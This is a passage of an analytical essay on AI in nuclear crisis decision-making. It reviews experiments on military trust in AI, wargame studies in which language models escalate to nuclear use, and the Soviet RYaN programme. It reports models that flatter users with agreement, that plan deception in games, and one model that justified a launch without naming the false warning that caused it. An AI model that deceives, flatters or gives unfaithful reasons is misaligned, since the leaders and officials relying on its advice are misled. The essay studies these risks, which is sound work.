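In the largest military experiments, participants were reluctant to trust AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was clearest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

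In the second experiment, more detailed information about each recommendation closed the gap. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

The result is hard to reconcile with press reports from Gaza that some operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target identified by Israel's Lavender system. People may be more careful when they know researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong about how operators made these decisions, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, an operator could approve a doubtful target because the rules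 allowed it, whatever she thought of the software. A government could create the same problem by requiring a higher alert level whenever an estimate passed a fixed threshold.

The Israeli experiments are better evidence of how people respond to an AI recommendation to strike than of how they respond to an AI warning of attack. An officer who distrusts the AI in a targeting experiment can refuse to attack and spare the people near the target, whereas a leader who distrusts a warning of nuclear attack may leave her own country exposed. When civilians are at risk, moral reluctance and fear both encourage the officer to hold back, but fear may push the leader to act while moral reluctance restrains her.

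Some people may ignore the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* put participants in realistic simulations in which they had to decide whether to use lethal force. The results suggested that people sometimes give an AI system's information no weight. Researchers who ask only whether humans trust AI too much could miss this.

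### Experts in a crisis over Taiwan

People with more time and expertise may question the machine instead of obeying or ignoring it. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment gathered technology and regional specialists to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) report that they offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. They treated the AI as another adviser to be questioned before they trusted it, and this slowed the decision.

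James Johnson treats this delay as a danger. Chivvis and Kavanagh think it could make the United States lose the initiative, but that it could also be worthwhile if the AI challenged the group's assumptions or suggested options nobody had considered. The leader who has until the evening would probably do well to spend an hour asking why the software predicts an attack.

Participants saw how a group could defer to AI. One compared having such a system at the table to having Henry Kissinger there. A junior analyst might hesitate to contradict a system with that kind of reputation, especially if time was short and the senior people already agreed with it. The department that built the system could also gain influence. If the Defense Department had the most money and the best AI, its assumptions could shape the options that reached the president.

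The experts also found China's intentions much harder to interpret when they had intelligence that an AI system was making the country's decisions, because an aggressive move might have been deliberate or a software error. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate after an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than after a human operator made the same mistake. A leader might therefore be cautious about her own AI and still assume that a rival's AI did exactly what the rival wanted.

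The Carnegie exercise was a discussion among experts, without a working AI system or a comparison group. Christopher Whyte's "Bolts from the blue" provides a more controlled test. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, he ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals and compared crises with no AI, with AI as an aid, and with AI that could make decisions on its own. The professionals behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis when AI was only a tactical aid, but they hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when it was in charge of several parts of the response.

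Whyte's results suggest that hesitation depends on how much authority the AI has. A leader who would never let software order an alert might accept its estimate with little thought, because an estimate looks like ordinary staff work. Whyte also doubts that familiarity alone will solve the problem, since people facing a new system are unsure about what it can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible.

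### Do percentages mislead?

An AI forecast may influence decision-makers partly because it is expressed as a number. Ken Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argued in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that analysts should stick to phrases such as "highly likely". He said a 67 per cent chance "sounds really precise" and makes it seem that analysts know what will happen when they do not.

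*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear in experiments with 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, including a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that there was a 65 per cent chance. They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

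In one group of 199 officials, who read only this version of the hostage rescue, numbers reduced support for acting, the opposite of what Pollack's view implies. Average support for the operation was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other group, of 208 officials, read about three kinds of operation with different chances of success. Numbers lowered its support for acting by 0.92 points for the same version of the hostage rescue, but by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance.

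One possible reason is that "likely" sounds stronger than 65 per cent. An official who takes the word to mean 80 per cent will be less keen on the operation after seeing the real figure. If this is right, a number would make people more cautious when it is lower than they had assumed, and might make them bolder when it is higher. The experiments are evidence against the idea that any number makes officials rush, but they used estimates from human analysts, and people may treat a percentage from a machine differently.

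Numbers may be more of a problem for the people who produce them. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, Friedman and colleagues found that using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly those who were already poor at estimating. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a later and larger study by Friedman, found similar biases whether people used words or numbers. It analysed more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners.

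The officials were much too certain of their answers. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time, and when they gave it a 10 per cent chance, it was true 32 per cent of the time. They were especially likely to believe false statements. Ninety-six per cent of them would have scored better if they had expressed less certainty in every answer. These were quick answers to survey questions, and officials would take more care over a real crisis. Two minutes of training made them significantly less overconfident.

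Still, the alternative to an AI estimate is usually a human one. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, a general puts it at 90, and a leader is inclined to trust the general because he knows the rival. If the general is as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's study, the leader would be wiser to move some way towards the machine's estimate, even though siding with the general may look more independent.

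### Advice that agrees and advice that argues

In the aircraft and North Korea experiments, people received the AI's advice once and could not question it. A leader using a current language model could ask for its reasons, object to them and ask again. Such questioning might expose a weak argument, but it also gives the model more chances to persuade or flatter her.

Johnson worries that language models tend to agree with their users. Such agreement would be weak evidence. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack and asks a model whether her suspicion is right. If the model would agree in 80 per cent of cases when an attack was coming and 20 per cent when it was not, its agreement should raise her estimate to 31 per cent. If its tendency to agree with users raises those figures to 90 and 60 per cent, its agreement should raise her estimate only to about 14 per cent.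 The model's reply might be identical in both cases, so she could not tell from reading it how strong the evidence was.

Asking a model for an explanation does not fully solve the problem, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. In Tao's experiment, GPT-3.5 launched in nine cases after the false warning, and in five of them it justified the launch without mentioning the warning. It described the early warning data as high-risk, though it had never launched on the same data alone. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence of how often newer models do the same. But a leader who reads a convincing list of troop movements could still be reading a justification for a recommendation that was caused by another system's mistake.

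The Israeli personnel became more willing to accept AI recommendations that came with more detail. This is an improvement if the detail helps people judge the recommendation, but dangerous if it only makes the recommendation look more thorough. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs encourage people to verify an answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the satellite image and a note of what would prove the forecast wrong would therefore help the leader more than a longer argument.

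### What officials think AI can do

People's trust in an AI forecast also depends on what they already believe about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, conducted between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

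Many respondents expected AI to be good at strategic warning. Sixty-one per cent chose intelligence analysis and predictive threat assessment among the areas where AI offered the military most, second only to cyber defence at 73 per cent. In their written answers, they hoped AI would find connections that people miss and give more time to respond. But they disagreed about how far to trust it. Some expected AI to combine information far better than people can, while others wanted a human analyst to check whatever it produced.

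The 42 people who answered the questions on nuclear weapons were warier. Half thought the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits, and 21 per cent took a positive view. Sixty-two per cent ranked faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three dangers, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. Several trusted language models less than older kinds of software, whose workings an engineer can trace. One feared that leaders would put too much faith in AI predictions of an adversary's response.

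These answers show that the danger is well known among people who work on the subject, but not how those people would behave in a crisis. Someone who fears automation bias may expect to see it in others. Respondents could also skip the nuclear questions, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

In the foreword, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner warn that officials who misjudge AI may rely on it too much in some areas and underestimate it in others. In a single meeting, an adviser who thinks language models only make things up might dismiss a forecast from a system with an excellent record, while a colleague who expects machines to surpass people within a few years might accept one from an untested system.

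### When a leader is likelier to defer

The evidence suggests that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when they have little time, cannot easily check its answer, doubt their own ability and have seen it do well. Knowing a little about AI may make them defer more. People are more likely to resist when they have seen the system fail, when it recommends killing and gives few reasons, or when they can turn to human experts.

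A leader might doubt a machine's forecasts early in a nuclear crisis and defer to them later. On Monday, with her advisers around her, she might question a forecast as the Carnegie experts did. On Thursday night, she would have ten minutes to decide, after three days of accurate forecasts. Her situation would then be more like that of Tao's players, who had less than two minutes and an AI that had not yet failed. She might defer despite her earlier doubts, because each correct forecast since Monday would have given her a reason to drop them.

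No study has observed heads of government using AI estimates in a nuclear crisis. They may respond differently from the cadets and volunteers in the experiments, who had less power and less at stake. Peter Singer expects leaders to be too self-confident to follow a machine against their own judgement. A leader with her own sources might also find it easy to reject a forecast she disliked, or she might accept one uncritically because it supported what she already wanted to do.

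The people who prepare a leader's briefing are much more like the people in the experiments than she is. Suppose an analyst sees that the software estimates a 60 per cent chance of an attack, and he raises his own estimate from 20 to 55 per cent. The leader receives both his report and the software's forecast. Because she is wary of AI, she asks what the human experts think and is told that they agree with the software. She follows their advice, although the analyst's estimate came mostly from the software.

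## Whether generated scenarios exaggerate escalation

An estimate that reaches a leader through both her software and her analysts does more harm if the software is biased towards war. Many people now believe it is, mainly because of a tournament in early 2026 in which language models played the leaders of nuclear powers and often turned to nuclear weapons. Models may produce more escalation than people would in the same position. This is easy to confuse with the possibility that reading about escalation makes people think it more likely, which could happen even if the models had no such bias.

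### Three models and 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in a series of crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader described in the instructions as unpredictable.

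On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. They chose from a list of 30 actions adapted from an escalation ladder that Herman Kahn published in 1965. The list ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and border fighting to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave every action a number between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

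The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A lead of five points won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities earned much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose any nuclear action, even a signal, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The program told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the escalation. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

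### What the 95 per cent counts

Singer writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses the same figure for nuclear signalling in its title, threatened nuclear strikes in its first sentence and tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne.

In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21). In the same share of games, at least one side reached level 450, which Payne labels tactical nuclear use. But two of the actions above that level are only threats. At 850 a state aims at major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a last warning. A game in which a model made such a threat without firing anything would still count as nuclear use, so the share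 of games with a nuclear strike may be below 95 per cent.

These are the shares of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or higher (limited nuclear use, or a threat above that level) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher (threat to destroy cities, or worse) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
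| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

A share of games also sounds more alarming than a share of decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had a 9 per cent chance of reaching level 450, independently of the others, then 95 per cent of games would include at least one:

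1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95

### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all four against the other models, but it won six of eight with deadlines. It reached level 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with deadlines. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with deadlines, although it escalated about as far in both.

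In a game over mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

The games with deadlines also had more frightening instructions. One set told the models that the enemy was about to launch, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story. GPT-5.2 reportedly held back in earlier rounds of that first-strike scenario, when Payne did not enforce the deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered. If so, a leader's staff might get a more aggressive answer from a model just by mentioning that the leader must decide by evening.

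### What the models wrote about their choices

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, including discussion of their opponents' beliefs, plans for deception and concerns about their own reputations. The program passed each model's assessment and forecast to the step in which the model chose an action, so the reasoning could have influenced the choice.

However, much of the reasoning repeated the instructions. In one game, Claude cited "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'" as a reason to press its advantage. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it treated its unpredictability as a weapon. But Claude also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" when it played the leader that the instructions described as unpredictable.

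The models' written reasoning was also a poor guide to what they would do. Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation but threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 recognised that its opponents were exploiting its restraint but kept holding back. The program also required any model that matched or exceeded its opponent's predicted move to explain why it accepted the risk, so some of the statements about accepting risk were compulsory. The reasoning shows which arguments the models could produce, but not which of them caused a decision, or that a model escalated because it felt no fear.

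### Would people have escalated less?

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show that models escalate more than people do. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action that real crises lack, so comparing the models with real leaders would be unfair. A fair test would have people and models play the same game.

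In the first widely cited experiments, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five then-current models play the governments of several countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

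In a 2024 experiment that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an American automated weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Language models then simulated the same teams. People and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models also imitated particular people poorly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now several generations old.

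A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), gives a milder picture. It compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were similar to people's in the early rounds but diverged later. The models justified their choices mostly by appealing to stability, coordination and lower risk, and reasoned little about how to defeat an adversary.

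CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes a 2025 benchmark of more than 60,000 questions and answers based on 400 scenarios. Some models were much more inclined to escalate than others. All of them were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. Yet the models strongly preferred cooperation in questions about diplomacy and alliances. The researchers compared the models with one another, so a model that ranked as hawkish might still be less hawkish than a human adviser.

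One game suggests that AI can also make an adversary too calm. In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior officers. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a crisis that began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged film that made Norway look like the aggressor. It kept up the pressure through all five turns but never made a nuclear threat.

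The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised this use of deniable pressure, but they thought the AI was more logical and measured than the real Kremlin, which has made sudden, disproportionate moves and theatrical nuclear threats. This is partly because the instructions penalised escalation and did not describe Vladimir Putin's personality or attitude to risk. An analyst who relied on such a game might underestimate the danger of a Russian nuclear threat.

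### Why models escalate in some games

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. As League and Dawson quote them, that text is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies, deterrence theory" and has relatively little about de-escalation. This is plausible, because strategists wrote at length about how to fight a nuclear war, and less is written about crises that fade away.

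An experiment comparing languages supports the idea that training text matters. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game, when launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. In a version where the country was certain to win without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English, but in none in Japanese. A further test kept the question in English and varied only the language the model reasoned in. Claude recommended launching in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent in Japanese, where it often brought up the human cost. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. But five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

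The rules and goals of a game also seem to have a large effect. League and Dawson had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers and set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, both in this version and in a second one that gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked instead of choosing from a list, so League and Dawson do not know which feature made their game calmer than Payne's.

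Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The more escalatory side gained territory on every turn, so a concession would almost always have lost ground. Saving lives did not count towards victory, and an all-out nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. Under those rules, a person playing to win might also have made no concessions.

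Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and how often it chose nuclear weapons depended heavily on the task. The last row comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

| Task for GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Lead a country in Payne's open-ended games | 17% of games |
| Lead a country in Payne's games with deadlines | 100% of games |
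| Advise a country that wins at once if it launches (Touchent) | 93–100% of answers |
| Recommend one of five responses to a real nuclear-armed state (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's figures use the broad definition that includes the gravest threats, and a model has many chances to choose nuclear use in a game but only one in an answer. Even so, differences this large within one model are hard to explain by its training text alone. The text may determine which arguments the model can make, while the goal and the rules affect which ones it uses.

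Models also differ under identical conditions. When launching was unnecessary in Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended it, while GPT-5.2 did so almost every time. But Opus recommended a launch in 90 per cent of English-language runs when its side would otherwise lose.

Even if the rules explain the escalation, the problem remains, because governments also want to win. A staff that asks a model how to settle a dispute on its country's terms gives it much the same goal that led League and Dawson's players to use nuclear weapons. Newer models may respond differently. The benchmark came out in August 2026 but tested models that were already several months old, and none of the studies that name their models tested one released after early 2026.

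### Playing a leader and advising one

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos but that models already advise human strategists. The tournament is weak evidence about how models behave as advisers. A model playing a leader must commit to one move every turn and tries to win, whereas an adviser can offer several options or ask for more information, and somebody else decides. Touchent's results show that calling a model an adviser is not enough to make it cautious if the game still rewards launching.

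Forecasting an adversary's move is also a different task from choosing one's own. Payne's models did both, and a model that escalated readily did not necessarily expect its opponent to do the same. On average, GPT-5.2 predicted actions 43 points milder on Payne's scale than those its opponents took, Gemini predicted actions 55 points harsher, and Claude's average error was close to zero. Some of the worst errors were failures to foresee an attack. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a large conventional offensive, noting that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war, so Gemini's forecast would have falsely reassured a leader who relied on it.

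The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is closer to a test of advice. International relations experts wrote 76 scenarios about escalation, and the researchers asked eight models to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. They repeated each question five times with the options in random order. The models hardly ever chose nuclear force, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

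The models also gave inconsistent advice. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat and then get different advice a minute later. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, which could reflect real differences in doctrine. The researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison, so they could not tell whether any of these rates was too high. The models also could not choose to send a private message or consult allies.

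Longer scenarios bring a further risk because a model may also decide what happens after each move. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that the model's wording determines both what a government attempts and what becomes true in the game. If a player orders a blockade and the model acting as umpire writes that a ship's captain opened fire, the crisis has escalated even though no player chose to escalate. Matlin wants governments to keep such games out of planning and crisis response unless someone has made an auditable case that they are safe.

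### How imagining an event changes its apparent odds

Even a balanced model could mislead a leader who asked it only for stories about war. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people shortly before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. People who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than people who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the election. Carroll found a similar effect with a college football team's coming season.

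The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this by asking students to imagine catching an unfamiliar disease. Those who read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while vague, hard-to-picture symptoms had the opposite effect. A generated scenario with named bases, a timetable and a film of missiles in flight is very easy to picture.

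Added detail can lead even professional forecasters to break the rules of probability. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The extra detail could only make the event less likely, yet the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high.

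Splitting an outcome into its parts can also make it seem more likely. For *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 per cent. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent. Naming the causes reminded students of cases they would otherwise have overlooked.

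Philip Tetlock found that experts make the same mistake about politics. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists worked through detailed scenarios for Canada's future, including the secession of Quebec. They raised their estimates for so many of these futures that the probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. Flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than experts attached to one big idea, because they could see how almost any story might come true. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow also asked specialists to look back at the Cuban missile crisis. Those who considered the various ways it could have turned violent, including nuclear ones, thought a violent ending had been more likely than did those who judged all the violent endings together.

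These experiments predate language models, and none tested how AI-generated war scenarios affect officials' estimates. But this effect alone could be enough to lead planners to see extreme moves as normal, as Johnson fears.

### Five routes to nuclear use

Suppose a leader's advisers put the chance of nuclear use in a crisis at 5 per cent. They then ask a model how it might happen and receive five detailed stories: a radar fault, a sunk submarine, a commander who loses contact with the capital, a strike to avoid losing a conventional war, and a warning shot that goes wrong. Each seems unlikely but possible, so the advisers give each a 4 per cent chance. If no two of them can happen together, the total is:

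5 × 4% = 20%

The estimate has quadrupled without any new evidence. Even if the routes were independent and more than one could happen, the total would be about 18 per cent. A leader who would raise the alert at 15 per cent would now raise it.

Asking the model for stories of restraint as well would help. Suppose it writes five accounts of the crisis ending peacefully, for example through a hotline call or a quiet exchange of concessions, and the advisers give each a 30 per cent chance. The ten estimates then add up to 170 per cent, which is impossible if only one of the ten can happen. If the advisers scale them down proportionally to total 100, the chance of nuclear use falls from 20 per cent to 12 per cent (20/170), which is still more than double the original figure.

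Scaling the probabilities to total 100 per cent corrects less of the exaggeration if only nuclear use is split into separate scenarios. If advisers give five routes to nuclear use 4 per cent each and all other outcomes a combined 95 per cent, the chance of nuclear use after scaling is still 17 per cent (20/115). The result depends on how many scenarios the advisers list for each outcome. A safer method is to estimate the overall chance of nuclear use first, from base rates and current evidence, and then divide it among the routes. If that chance is 5 per cent, the five routes would average 1 per cent each, or less if the advisers reserved some of the 5 per cent for routes nobody had thought of.

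The original 5 per cent could also be too low. In experiments from the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people incomplete lists of reasons why a car might not start, and the participants, including mechanics, greatly underestimated how much was missing. A generated story might reveal a real danger that the advisers had missed, for instance that the commander in the third route has authority to launch if he loses contact with the capital. The advisers should then check whether this is true. If it is, they have a reason to raise the total, and they can tell the leader which fact changed their minds.

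## Whether forecasts can help bring about the crisis they predict

An exaggerated estimate is more dangerous if acting on it frightens the rival into taking the predicted action. The closest historical precedent is RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a Soviet programme of the 1980s that looked for signs of an American nuclear attack. It had long lists of warning signs, hundreds of staff and, by American accounts, a computer model that tracked the danger to the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how much of it worked and whether it helped bring the world close to war in 1983.

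### A score for the balance of power

Soviet leaders had reasons to fear a surprise attack. Many remembered the German invasion of 1941, and in the late 1970s most of their bombers and submarines would have needed hours or days to prepare for war. The fullest American account of their response is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released most of it in 2015.

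The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, reportedly developed the computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and natural resources. The program combined these data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

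The experts believed that a score of 60 would keep the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike, though they preferred 70. Below 40, the country would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee its security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

The model measured strength, but its users treated the result as a warning of attack because they assumed that the United States might strike if it became strong enough. A weak Soviet economy could therefore lower the score and make an attack look closer, even if American plans had not changed.

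The board suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. The KGB reportedly sent the model's results every month to the Politburo, the ruling committee. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the model's score falling below 40. But the board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence of any war plan based on the score.

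### What Moscow asked its officers to find

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He seems to have been less alarmed in private. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) quotes him telling the head of East Germany's secret police in July that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war".

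The KGB nevertheless ordered its stations abroad to search for signs of an attack. Some of its requests, such as those for NATO's war plans, made obvious sense. More strangely, it also told officers to follow the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings in the United States, and to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices in Britain. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new.

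The London officers who reported on politics did not believe an attack was near, but they sent Moscow whatever matched its list. In March 1984 headquarters praised a report about a local blood donor campaign as especially interesting. The same month, the station copied a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. These reports usually gave no source, so readers in Moscow had little way of knowing that they came from the news.

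The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called it a "vicious circle", according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files.

The KGB's list of warning signs helped to cause the problem. Its November 1984 catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, covers military, intelligence and civil defence activity, among other things. By 1986 the KGB was using 292 signs, including unusually full car parks at the White House. If each sign had only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month, officers would see about 15 of them every month. Moscow would have had to know how many signs appeared in peacetime to judge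 whether 15 was alarming.

Some officials saw the danger. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that they had to avoid being deceived by faulty signs. Wolf wanted officers to keep checking whether events amounted to a crisis. The United States may also have added to the false evidence. According to the board, American agencies sometimes gave their double agents material that the other side could have read as a plan to strike first.

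### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. Relations between the Soviet Union and the West were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to put new missiles in West Germany. That year's exercise used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

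Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. They also used helicopters to carry nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units. The board concluded that the Soviet side was "genuinely worried", but found it hard to gauge how worried. It thought some units were preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO attack hidden by the exercise.

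The American response may have mattered more than the Soviet alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw the alert and advised against raising American readiness to match. In a 1989 memo he asked what might have happened if the United States had begun to prepare its own forces. In its reply, the CIA accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences". The National Security Archive (2025), an American research organisation, published both documents after the State Department quietly removed them from an official history.

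Simon Miles, a historian who has worked in the archives of several former Soviet allies, thinks the near miss is a myth. He argues that RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. East German officers knew the script of Able Archer in advance, and they explained in their report that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November.

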